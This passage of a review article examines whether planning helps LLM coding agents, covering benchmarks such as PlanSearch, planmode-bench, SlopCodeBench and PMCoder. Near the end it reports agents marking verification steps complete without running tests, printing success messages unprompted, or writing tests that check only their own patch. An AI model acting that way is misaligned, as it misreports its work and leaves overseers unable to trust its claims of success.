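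With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single direct attempt solved 40.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems, and 200 direct attempts solved 55.6% at least once. Writing a new plan before each attempt raised the second figure to 70.2%, and the full method, which also searches over observations, reached 77.0%. Writing new plans therefore accounted for about two thirds of the full method's gain over repeated direct attempts.

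However, PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt, including Sonnet's. Wang, Cassano and colleagues explain this with an invented set of three problems. Suppose one method solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and a more varied method with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first method averages 53% on one attempt and the second only 13%. But the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so after 20 attempts the first method averages 67% and the second 84%. The varied method tries the likely solutions less often and other solutions more often, and some of those solve problems that would otherwise have gone unsolved.

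A coding agent usually has to deliver one change, so the single-attempt result is the relevant one unless something can choose among the candidates, as tests that the agent can run may do. When Wang, Cassano and colleagues used each problem's public tests to discard bad programs, Sonnet with PlanSearch reached 77.1% with 20 submissions instead of 200. It still had to generate all the candidates, at about 1,428 tokens each, compared with 244 for a direct attempt. At equal token use, PlanSearch began to outperform direct attempts only at around 10,000 tokens per problem.

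### Supplying a correct plan

Newer experiments separate planning from coding by giving models plans written by experts. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) used 83 problems from university and regional programming contests. Each came with an editorial, an explanation of the solution by the person who set or tested the problem. The researchers asked 19 models to write a C++ program directly, after writing their own editorial, or from the expert's editorial. The table shows six of the models and the average for all 19.

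| Model | Direct | Own plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

The expert's plan helped every model. The models' own plans helped eight, hurt ten and made no difference to one. With one attempt at each of 83 problems, a single model's score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so most individual changes in the "own plan" column could be chance. But the group as a whole showed no clear benefit from self-written plans.

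Coding was also a bottleneck. On the hardest third of the problems, the average success rate rose from 8.0% to only 16.5% with the expert's plan, so most attempts failed even when the model was given the solution.

Hadhoud and colleagues had a medal-winning contest programmer check 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Of the 15 sound plans, 12 led to programs that passed, while none of the seven unsound plans did. Planning therefore succeeded 55% of the time overall, and would beat coding without a plan only if that succeeded less often. The sample is tiny, and hard problems can cause both bad plans and bad code, so the seven failures don't prove that a bad plan ruins a program the model would otherwise have got right.

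Pan and colleagues tested how plans affect code by damaging good ones. Three stronger models wrote programs for LiveCodeBench problems, beginning each with comments that described their approach. The researchers then put these comments at the start of four weaker models' programs. On problems the stronger model had solved, this raised the weaker models' success rate by 17.2 percentage points on average. Next, an LLM introduced one error into each correct set of comments, changing the algorithm's name or a key step but keeping the length and tone. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems without supplied comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the damaged ones. The single error also removed the gain for the other three models.

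Qwen3-8B still solved almost half the problems after receiving a damaged plan, so *b* was far from zero. Its three figures give a break-even threshold of (0.536 − 0.482)/(0.708 − 0.482), or about 24%. Plans that are sometimes wrong in one step can therefore be well worth having if the correct ones contain something the model didn't know, but a plan built on the wrong idea is much riskier.

The order of the steps mattered less than their content. When Pan and colleagues shuffled the lines of the correct comments, about two thirds of the gain remained. The weaker models seem to have used the comments mainly as separate hints. This result may not carry over to agents, because it matters whether an agent reproduces a bug before or after fixing it.

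In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found that small models could make good use of plans from larger ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 37.7% of LiveCodeBench problems with plans from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, compared with 27.4% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solving them directly.

### The planner-coder gap

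In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead traced most of the failures they examined to coding. They tested three systems in which separate model calls plan, write and sometimes test a program. They reworded problems the systems had already solved, without changing the meaning, and collected the versions that the systems failed in all ten attempts. In a sample of 150 failures, 113 had a logically correct plan that the code failed to implement, 23 had a faulty plan, and 14 came from ambiguous problems.

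In one HumanEval problem, "remove duplicates" means deleting every number that occurs more than once. The plan repeated the phrase without explaining it, and the code written from it kept one copy of each number. Other failures involved edge cases, complicated steps, branches of a condition, and phrases such as "at least as much as".

This seems to contradict the contest results, largely because the samples differ. Lyu and colleagues studied problems that the systems could already solve, so the models could usually find the right idea. The contest problems were harder, and finding the idea was often the main difficulty. Lyu and colleagues also tested much older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2).

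A plan labeled "correct" could also count as a bad plan if it includes the step "remove duplicates" without specifying what that means. For the date bug, "handle hyphenated dates properly" is correct but nearly useless to the next call, which needs an instruction such as "leave dates that start with a four-digit year unchanged." Lyu and colleagues added a model call that spelled out such details and checked the code against the plan. Combined with several rewordings of each problem, this call fixed 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures, depending on the system and benchmark.

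But more detail doesn't always help. On HumanEval, Jiang and colleagues cut their plans down to a few keywords and got 61.5%, slightly more than the 60.3% from full plans. Detail is useful where the next call would otherwise fill it in incorrectly, which may be rare on simple functions.

### When the model already reasons privately

A model's private reasoning could make a written plan redundant. *Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's advice to developers not to ask o1, an early reasoning model, to think step by step, because it already did so internally and the instruction could sometimes hurt performance. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) likewise suggested that prompting methods designed for older models might suit reasoning models poorly.

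The PlanSearch results fit this. With o1-mini, 200 direct attempts solved 90.8% of the problems at least once, and PlanSearch solved 91.3%. PlanSearch did worse than direct attempts with few attempts. But a score above 90% leaves little room for improvement, so these results are only weak evidence that planning had become useless.

Five of the models from the contest experiment in the table above are reasoning models: GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Writing a plan first raised their success rates by about one point on average, entirely because of DeepSeek-R1. The other four lost three points on average. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 14 problems is too large to dismiss, but the plan itself may not explain all of it, because making two calls also gives a reasoning model two chances to think.

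All five scored at least 12 points higher with the expert's plan, so plans can still help models that reason privately. A plan the model writes for itself mostly repeats what it can already work out, while an expert's plan can supply an idea the model would have missed.

Pan and colleagues tried to get newer models to supply such ideas themselves. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B to write a structured plan before coding, either in the same reply or in a separate call. The four changes in success rate ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none was significant.

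How much a written plan repeats the model's private reasoning may depend on the task. According to *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), private reasoning about new programs mostly consists of developing and checking implementations. For bug fixes, more of it goes into finding the fault and planning the repair, which is what a written plan for the date bug would contain. Some of this reasoning seems superfluous, since models given only half of their stored reasoning showed no significant loss of accuracy in the comparisons tested.

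For a single program, asking a reasoning model to write a plan seems to add little on average. Single-program tests can't measure how useful the plan is as a record for an agent's later calls.

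## Planning once before coding, tested against direct execution

Testing whether a plan helps an agent's later calls requires running the whole agent with and without one. In the simplest test, the agent attempts the same tasks both ways. When it plans, it writes the plan itself and carries it out without human correction.

### Plan mode on 22 tasks

Runpod's *is plan mode worth it?* reports a comparison known as planmode-bench. Runpod, a cloud-computing company, gave Claude Code 22 tasks and ran each one five times per mode, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Fifteen tasks involve real projects, such as adding a chat template to llama.cpp. The other seven are generic jobs, such as fixing an off-by-one error. There were three modes:

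- **One-shot:** Claude Code gets only the task and does everything in one session. This is direct execution.
- **Plan, then resume:** it plans with read-only tools, then continues in the same session with full permissions, so it still has everything it read.
- **Plan, then clear:** it saves the plan to a file, and a new session reads the file and does the work. Nothing else carries over.

Averaging the task scores and times and adding up the task costs gives:

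| | One-shot | Plan, then resume | Plan, then clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean score | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Total cost | $26.22 | $58.05 | $58.39 |
| Mean time per task | 6.3 min | 10.2 min | 12.3 min |

Planning more than doubled the cost and didn't change the average score. One-shot work and planning in a single session both scored 1,912 of 2,200 points. Based on the differences on individual tasks, the 95% interval for the average difference is about three points either way, so a large average benefit on tasks like these is unlikely. But one-shot work scored 94 or more on 12 of the 22 tasks, which left little room for planning to improve those scores.

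The scores are hard to interpret. Runpod doesn't explain how it assigned them, so a 41 could mean that 41% of some tests passed or that a language model graded the work 41 out of 100. It also doesn't report how much the five runs varied or give separate results for the two models. The unexplained scoring doesn't affect the cost and time figures.

Clearing the session saved no money and took about 20% longer than resuming it, probably because the new session had to read the code again. The scores barely changed, though, so the plan file usually contained enough to work from. The clearest exception was a task to add a stepper component to a user-interface library. Its score was 95 in one shot, 90 after planning and resuming, and 78 after planning and clearing.

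Runpod's procedure leaves out the engineer's review of the plan, which is part of Anthropic's case for plan mode.

### Why the lowest scores rose

Scores on some tasks changed much more than the average did. A rate-limiting task for the web framework FastAPI scored 41 in one shot, 59 with planning and resuming, and 50 with planning and clearing. The llama.cpp task rose from 56 in one shot to 66 with resuming and 64 with clearing. Planning and resuming lowered the score on a task for the Bun project from 95 to 86 and on one for vLLM from 91 to 83. These results could suggest that planning helps on hard tasks and hurts on easy ones, but they don't establish it.

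Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A task can end up at the bottom of the one-shot list because it is hard, because its five runs were unlucky, or both. Bad luck is unlikely to fully repeat in new runs, so low scores will tend to rise even if planning does nothing. High scores will tend to fall for the same reason, and a score of 100 cannot rise.

Suppose the FastAPI task has a true average of 50 in every mode, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. An average of five runs then has a standard error of about 9 points, so averages of 41 and 59 could both easily occur by chance. The gain in the other planning mode isn't independent confirmation, because both comparisons use the same five one-shot runs.

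One way to check for regression to the mean is to choose the hard tasks using scores from a mode outside the comparison. The three lowest-scoring tasks after planning and clearing were FastAPI, llama.cpp and a task for the image-generation library Diffusers. On those three, one-shot work averaged 53, while planning and resuming averaged 64. Choosing the tasks this way doesn't favour unlucky one-shot runs, so regression to the mean may not explain the whole gain. But the pattern covers only three tasks and was noticed after the results were in. Repeating those tasks many more times in each mode would be a much better test.

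### Agents that build on their own code

A plan might matter more when an agent has to build on its early decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into every part of the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it.

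The agent sees only the current checkpoint's specification and the code it has already written. It can't see the tests or the earlier conversation, so a plan from one checkpoint survives only if the agent saves it among the project's files. The researchers measure success in three ways:

- **Strict success:** the code passes every test for this checkpoint and all earlier ones.
- **Isolated success:** it passes every test for this checkpoint, whatever happens to the earlier ones.
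- **Core success:** it passes the tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows.

They also measure two kinds of poor code. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match any of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the extent to which complexity piles up in a few functions. Each function *f* gets a "mass":

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

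Cyclomatic complexity (CC) counts the independent paths through a function, so each extra `if` or loop usually adds one. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a CC of 12 has a mass of 120. Ten 16-line functions with a CC of 3 have a mass of 12 each, or 120 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion score of 0.5.

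The baseline prompt tells the agent to satisfy the specification and do nothing more. The plan-first prompt tells it to plan before coding, start with a simple solution, check edge cases and then refactor. OpenAI's Codex CLI ran three models once with each prompt:

| Model and prompt | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, baseline | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
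| GPT-5.3 Codex, plan-first | 8.2% | 21.4% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4, baseline | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, plan-first | 9.7% | 25.0% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5, baseline | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, plan-first | 8.2% | 24.0% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Strict success fell by 3.1 percentage points (from 22 checkpoints to 16), 1.0 point (from 21 to 19) and 6.6 points (from 29 to 16). If the checkpoints were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about three points, so only GPT-5.5's 6.6-point drop would stand out from chance variation.

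The checkpoints aren't independent. Strict success requires old tests to keep passing, so one unfixed mistake at the second checkpoint of an eight-checkpoint problem can cause seven failures. Counting problems instead of checkpoints avoids this. GPT-5.5 strictly solved at least one checkpoint in 18 of the 36 problems with the baseline prompt and in 11 with the plan-first prompt, a difference of 19 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. For GPT-5.4, the number rose from 13 to 14. The plan-first prompt probably didn't improve strict success and may have lowered it.

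The core gains are even weaker evidence. They amount to three extra checkpoints for GPT-5.3 Codex and one each for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

### Cleaner code, for uncertain reasons

The change in erosion is much clearer. Erosion fell by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.21 before rounding. Even if all the checkpoints in a problem counted as a single measurement, each difference would have a standard error of only about 0.05.

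Planning may not have caused the improvement, though, because the plan-first prompt also includes instructions to refactor and avoid heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and single-use variables. Orlanski and colleagues tested another prompt with similar style rules and no planning step, and it lowered erosion further, to 0.42, 0.28 and 0.21. The style rules could account for the whole improvement. The plan-first prompt also doesn't require a written plan, so the agent could have planned entirely in its private reasoning. A fair test of planning would keep the style rules in both prompts and require a written plan in only one.

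The code still got worse as the agents extended it, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The prompts improved the initial code but had little effect on this rate of decline. A plan for one checkpoint can't account for features the agent doesn't know about yet. The agent could still plan for likely changes, but its instructions are to write the simple solution first.

It's also unclear how much an agent benefits from lower erosion. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between a checkpoint's erosion and success at the next one, and only a weak correlation (0.167) between erosion and the next checkpoint's cost. A person may find the cleaner code easier to maintain, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

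Planning raised the cost by 3% to 15% here but more than doubled it in planmode-bench, probably because this prompt adds a few instructions to a single session, while Runpod's agent had to go through a separate read-only phase before starting work.

### Smaller gains and a misleading large one

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) found more encouraging results on SWE-bench Verified, using software that lets other models run inside Claude Code and OpenCode. In the planning version, the model first wrote a repair plan of up to eight steps without changing any code. It then received the plan in a second message, with instructions to follow it.

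Two open models of about 30 billion parameters, which other teams had trained for coding, solved slightly more tasks when they planned first. In Claude Code, one rose from 46.0% to 48.4% and the other from 50.8% to 52.8%. In OpenCode, they rose from 35.8% to 38.0% and from 26.2% to 28.0%. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but four in the same direction are more persuasive. In the main experiment, a model that solved 42.8% of the tasks without a plan solved 5.4 percentage points more with one. The planning turns did not count toward the 100-turn limit on the repair, so agents that planned could do more work in total.

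These results may be compatible with Runpod's. Most of the models were trained in a different harness, and an explicit plan may supply structure that Claude models already have in Claude Code. The tasks also differ. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to find the fault before fixing it, while most of Runpod's tasks start with a clear description of a new feature.

In *Planman*, Alexander Pavlov tests a Claude Code plugin that makes the model criticise and revise its plan before coding, using Opus 4.6 on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Direct execution solved 35 tasks at $0.54 per task, ordinary plan mode solved 35 at $0.70, and the plugin solved 37 at $1.23. Pavlov concludes that planning alone has no value, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several percentage points. The plugin's two extra solutions are just as inconclusive, and only its results include a retry.

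Of the 500 tasks, the plugin solved 374 and direct execution solved 300. Direct execution produced no patch for 78 tasks, which Pavlov counted as failures, and the plugin solved 60 of those. On the other 422 tasks, the plugin solved 32 that direct execution missed, while direct execution solved 18 that the plugin missed. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time if the plugin made no difference. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on why the direct runs produced no patches, which Pavlov doesn't explain. The 500-task comparison did not include plan mode without the criticism.

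Comparing different agents can also make planning look more helpful than it is. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that agents that wait longer before their first edit tend to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, waited until about step nine, while the much older Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately. But Opus 4.5 is better in many other ways, so its higher success rate doesn't show that waiting would have helped the older model.

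### What developers report

OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-4.1* that prompting the model, which has no private reasoning, to plan explicitly raised its SWE-bench Verified pass rate by 4%. That is 20 more tasks if it means four percentage points. The prompt asked the model to plan before every tool call and reflect on the results, so this wasn't a test of one plan written at the start. OpenAI also added reminders to keep working and to look things up instead of guessing, and the three instructions together raised the score by "close to 20%".

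Microsoft's *Introducing Planning in Visual Studio (Public Preview)* (October 2025) says that the stronger models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 15% higher success and resolved 20% more tasks on SWE-bench with planning. Microsoft doesn't explain how success differs from resolving tasks, or give the original scores. Its agent also revised the plan as it worked, so the gains may not come from the initial plan alone.

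According to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), task failures fell by 9.5% when a second agent reviewed the plans written by Jules, Google's coding agent. If that reduction is relative, a 40% failure rate would fall to about 36%. Jules planned both with and without the reviewer, so this result can't show whether planning is better than starting immediately.

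OpenAI's advice for its coding models later became more cautious. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers to remove instructions that make the model announce a plan at the start, because these can make it stop before the work is done. The model probably stops because a plan with no tool call ends the agent loop.

The warning is about announcing a plan, but OpenAI still wants the model to plan. In its suggested prompt, OpenAI tells the model to gather context, plan, implement and test without waiting for further instructions. It also tells the model to skip the plan tool for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks, never make a one-step plan, and not finish with only a plan unless the user asked for one. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* likewise tells the model to carry out a plan instead of ending its turn with one, if it has permission.

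Yet OpenAI recommends plan mode to people using Codex, so that the agent can gather context and ask questions before it starts. The advice differs because a developer at the keyboard can answer questions and approve a plan, while an unattended agent that stops to present one may leave the job unfinished. OpenAI gives no success rates with these later recommendations, so they don't show that planning makes newer models less capable.

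O'Connor also tried the reminder to research, plan, implement and verify on GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The agent solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed without the reminder and failed two that it had solved. A split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time by chance, so the result is compatible with no effect on success. The cost fell by 7%, whereas it had risen at the lower effort settings. This suggests that a planning prompt doesn't always increase the cost, perhaps because some plans prevent wasted work.

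### Does planning make results more consistent?

Planning could make an agent more predictable without raising its average success rate. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks on any attempt, while another always solves five and never solves the other five. Both average 50%. If each agent attempts every task three times, the first will succeed all three times on 12.5% of the tasks, on average, and the second on 50%.

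*Pass^3* is the chance that all three attempts succeed, and *Pass@3* is the chance that at least one does. The first agent has a Pass@3 of 87.5% and the second has 50%. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives an example with five attempts, three of them successful. Any group of three includes at least one success, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible groups contains all three successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

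Coding agents often get different results when they repeat the same task. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' Pass@3 scores, which count tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, are often two to three times their Pass^3 scores, which count tasks solved in all three. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one unchanged agent had the same outcome on only 16 of 32 test scenarios. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts at 980 web-development tasks, run with the same setup, and found that 11.5% of the outcomes differed.

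*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests a reason that planning might help. An agent may choose a different strategy on each run, and some strategies are less robust than others. Reusing one plan should reduce this variation, but a bad plan would then fail every time, as some of the fixed sketches in the PlanSearch experiments nearly did. The planning agents in this section's experiments usually wrote a new plan for each run, so their strategies could still vary.

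There is very little direct evidence on whether planning once before coding improves consistency. Microsoft says planning makes its agent more predictable and consistent but publishes no repeated-run figures. Orlanski and colleagues ran each model only once per prompt. Runpod ran each task five times in every mode, enough for a rough comparison of consistency, but published only the averages.

There is better evidence for testing the code. Hamdi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 17 engineering-simulation tasks, with five attempts at each. Its Pass^3 was 65.9% when it wrote the code in one reply and 77.1% when it could run and revise the code. Adding a separate agent to write tests raised Pass^3 to 88.8%. Pass@3 rose much less, from 90.6% to 96.5% and then 97.6%, so most of the improvement came from solving the same tasks more reliably. They didn't test a planning step.

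## Keeping and revising a plan during the work

A plan that an agent writes once, before coding, moves further back in the conversation with every tool call. If a test fails, the plan doesn't change unless something prompts the model to revise it. A persistent plan is meant to fix both problems. The harness puts the current version into the model's input on every turn, and the model revises it as the work goes on.

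### How the harness keeps a plan in view

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, published the prompts for one such design. On the date bug, it would work like this:

1. The system prompt tells the model that on any task of about three steps or more, its first action must be a call to the plan tool, `update_plan`. Since no plan exists yet, a reminder on the first turn repeats the request.
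2. The model calls the tool with its five steps, from "reproduce the fault" to "run the whole suite", and marks the first as in progress.
3. The harness keeps the list in its own memory, outside both the codebase and the conversation.
4. Before each later turn, the harness adds the current list to the model's input. It doesn't save this copy in the history, so forty turns don't leave forty copies behind.
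5. When the year-first test fails, the model replaces the list with a complete new one that has a step for year-first dates.
6. The model marks each item as completed when it finishes it, and ends the job with a short summary.

The plan survives when the harness shortens or summarises the conversation, because the harness supplies the list from its own memory. But nothing checks the statuses, so the model can mark "run the whole suite" as completed without running it.

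A list like this could help with three problems, one of which is forgotten goals. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, writes in *Seeing like an agent* (2026) that the product launched with a todo list because the model needed one to stay on track. Claude still often forgot what it had to do, so the team added a reminder every five turns.

A model can also stop too early, because writing a closing summary ends its run. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up early as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit. A list that still shows pending items makes the model less likely to write a closing summary next.

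The last problem is the opposite one, in which the model keeps testing a fix that already works. A list with every item complete gives the model a cue to stop, so keeping a list could lengthen some runs and shorten others.

### Turning the plan on and off

Fan and colleagues tested this by keeping one ReAct loop fixed and switching the plan on and off. To switch it off, they removed the planning instructions, the first-turn reminder, the list on later turns and the tool. They kept the rest of the system prompt, including instructions to explore the code, read files before changing them, run tests where appropriate and finish with a summary. The agent without a plan therefore still had a developer's workflow and could plan in its reasoning.

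The study tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model in three sizes, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 once per condition, with up to 300 steps per task. The context window was 128,000 tokens. When a conversation filled 60% of the usable space, the harness replaced bulky old tool results with short stubs, and at 85% it also summarised the oldest events.

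| Benchmark and model | Success, no plan | Success, plan | Cost per task, no plan | Cost per task, plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Mistral | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
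| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 30B | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron 550B | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Terminal-Bench, Mistral | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that planning raises success for weaker models but costs more, while for stronger models it mainly saves money, with slightly lower success. The finding for weaker models applies only to the 30B model. On SWE-bench, the 120B model cost more with a plan and solved 13 fewer tasks.

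The 30B model's gain on SWE-bench is the only statistically significant difference in success. On Terminal-Bench, the differences are at most four tasks.

The ranking changes when it is based on cost per solved task. The plan raised this cost from about $0.15 to $0.36 for the 30B model on SWE-bench, even though the agent solved nearly twice as many tasks. The cost fell from $4.88 to $3.54 for the 550B model and from $6.74 to $4.58 for Mistral.

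The savings from planning look solid for Mistral and the 550B model, although the study ran each task only once per setup. Fan and colleagues also ran each model with a plan and the same context window under four other policies for handling long conversations, including doing nothing, which gives a rough check on noise. Mistral's five planned runs on SWE-bench cost between $3.10 and $3.27 per task, compared with $4.65 without a plan. The 550B model's planned runs cost between $2.08 and $2.64, compared with $3.31.

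Mistral's 40% saving on Terminal-Bench is shakier. The matched planned run cost $2.22 per task, but the other four cost between $3.32 and $4.16, which is about what the agent cost without a plan. (The policy in the matched run trims conversations earlier, which could explain part of the gap.)

The same check suggests that the small drops in success rate may be real. For each of the three larger models, the run without a plan solved more SWE-bench tasks than any of the five planned runs, though for two of the models it beat the best planned run by only 0.4 percentage points. These results are consistent with planning lowering the success rate by one or two points.

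### Where the runs stopped

Fan and colleagues then looked at how the plan changed the trajectories. On SWE-bench, the clearest differences were in how long the runs lasted and whether the agent ever made an edit.

| Model | Median turns, no plan | Median turns, plan | Runs without an edit, no plan | Runs without an edit, plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron 30B | 5 | 40 | 68.6% | 27.8% |
| Nemotron 120B | 27 | 33 | 15.6% | 24.4% |
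| Nemotron 550B | 108 | 74 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral | 68 | 53 | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Without a plan, the 30B model usually stopped almost immediately, and 58.4% of its runs ended while it was still searching for the relevant code, compared with 10.4% of runs with a plan.

The gain came from more runs getting as far as an edit. The plan doesn't seem to have made the edits any better. Of the 30B model's runs that made an edit, about 43% solved the task without a plan and 35% with one. This doesn't mean that planning made the edits worse, because the runs with a plan probably include harder tasks on which the agent would otherwise have stopped early.

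That leaves open whether the model needed a plan at all. A line on every turn telling it to keep working might have helped as much, and OpenAI's prompt for GPT-4.1 included such a reminder. Fan and colleagues removed the plan and its reminders together, so their experiment can't separate their effects. A useful experiment would compare a persistent plan with an equally frequent reminder without a plan.

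The 120B model, by contrast, ended more runs before making an edit when it had a plan. The 24.4% in the matched run may be unusually high, since the other planned runs ranged from 16.6% to 21.6%, but all five planned runs were above the 15.6% without a plan. A visible list of unfinished work evidently doesn't always keep an agent working.

For the two strongest models, early stopping was rare in both conditions, and most of the turns that disappeared were checks after an edit. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each turn, such as finding code, fixing it or verifying the fix. Three people checked 200 trajectories and agreed with about 94% of the labels.

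A run with fewer turns also has shorter inputs on average, so cost falls by a larger percentage than the number of turns. With a plan, the 550B model took 24% fewer turns, and its average input per turn was 12% smaller. Together, these imply about a third less total input, close to the 30% fall in cost. Mistral's turns fell by 23%, its average input by 15%, and its cost by 32%.

Fan and colleagues call the missing checks redundant, and most of them probably were, since the success rate changed little. But the number of failures in which the agent found the right lines and wrote a wrong patch rose from about 93 to 111 for the 550B model and from about 87 to 95 for Mistral. Both increases could be due to chance or to the agent no longer running a few useful tests.

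On Terminal-Bench, the plan extended some runs that would have stopped early and shortened some that would have gone on for a very long time. The second effect was larger for the 120B model, so its cost fell by about a quarter, and it solved 25 tasks with or without the plan.

The study provides much less evidence about forgotten goals. A plan outside the conversation should matter most when the context window is small and the harness has to discard a lot. Fan and colleagues tested windows as small as 32,000 tokens, but they removed the plan only at 128,000. At that size, even an agent that never shortened its conversation ran out of space in only 8.7% of SWE-bench runs on average, compared with 78.7% at 32,000.

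### Replanning when the agent is stuck

In that design, the model decides when to change the plan and when a step is complete, and it can easily get either wrong. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) reports an audit of nine runs that ended with a claim that the fix worked. In some, the agent had printed a success message without running a relevant test. In others, it had written a test that checked only what its own patch did.

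Their agent, PMCoder, uses ordinary code for part of both decisions. At the start, the planner makes its only model call, which splits the issue into subtasks and assigns each to a phase: exploration, hypothesis, implementation or verification. After every step, the code applies fixed rules to the last command and the model's stated reasoning to determine which phase the agent is in. For example, changing a file counts as implementation, and running tests counts as verification.

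PMCoder also keeps a memory of the attempt, with a record of every message, the files it involved and whether the command changed them. From this, and from the results of commands, the planner can tell when the work is going in circles. After a minimum of ten steps, it treats the agent as stuck if any of these counts gets too high:

- commands that fail, with a threshold of five;
- edits to the same file, with a threshold of six;
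- file reads without an edit, with a threshold of 15;
- repeats of the same action, with a threshold of eight.

The planner then marks the current subtask as failed and adds recovery steps. One standard recovery is to restore the edited files and attempt the fix again from a clean copy. A cooldown of eight steps prevents a burst of new plans. So replanning in PMCoder mostly means inserting a prepared recovery procedure, with no fresh call asking the model for a better idea. (Other researchers train the model to choose when to replan.)

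The plan also determines which memories the agent gets back. PMCoder always keeps the task and the most recent messages, then scores each older message *v* as

g(*v*) = λ × rel(*v*) − (1 − λ) × max sim(*v*, *u*)

Here rel(*v*) measures how relevant the message is to the current subtask, and sim(*v*, *u*) measures its overlap with a message *u* that PMCoder has already selected. With λ set to 0.7, relevance counts for more than novelty. If the agent were editing the hyphen branch in the date parser, the output of the failed year-first test should score well, while a second copy would score lower because it overlaps with the first. The memory budget is 20,000 tokens during exploration and 12,000 during implementation, when the agent needs a narrower set of facts.

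PMCoder adds a short version of the plan and these memories to the latest tool result only when the plan changes. The model can ignore the advice because the planner never blocks an action or reverts a file itself.

For 185 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, PMCoder also had a script that reproduced the reported bug. The same model had written these scripts beforehand from the issue text, without seeing the correct fix or the hidden tests. PMCoder reruns the script after edits, up to four times per task, and doesn't mark a verification step complete while the latest result shows the bug. A passing script was a useful but imperfect sign that a task was solved. Zhang and colleagues checked a subset of runs and found that the script passed for 18 of 20 solved tasks and 5 of 18 unsolved ones.

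### What PMCoder's gain consists of

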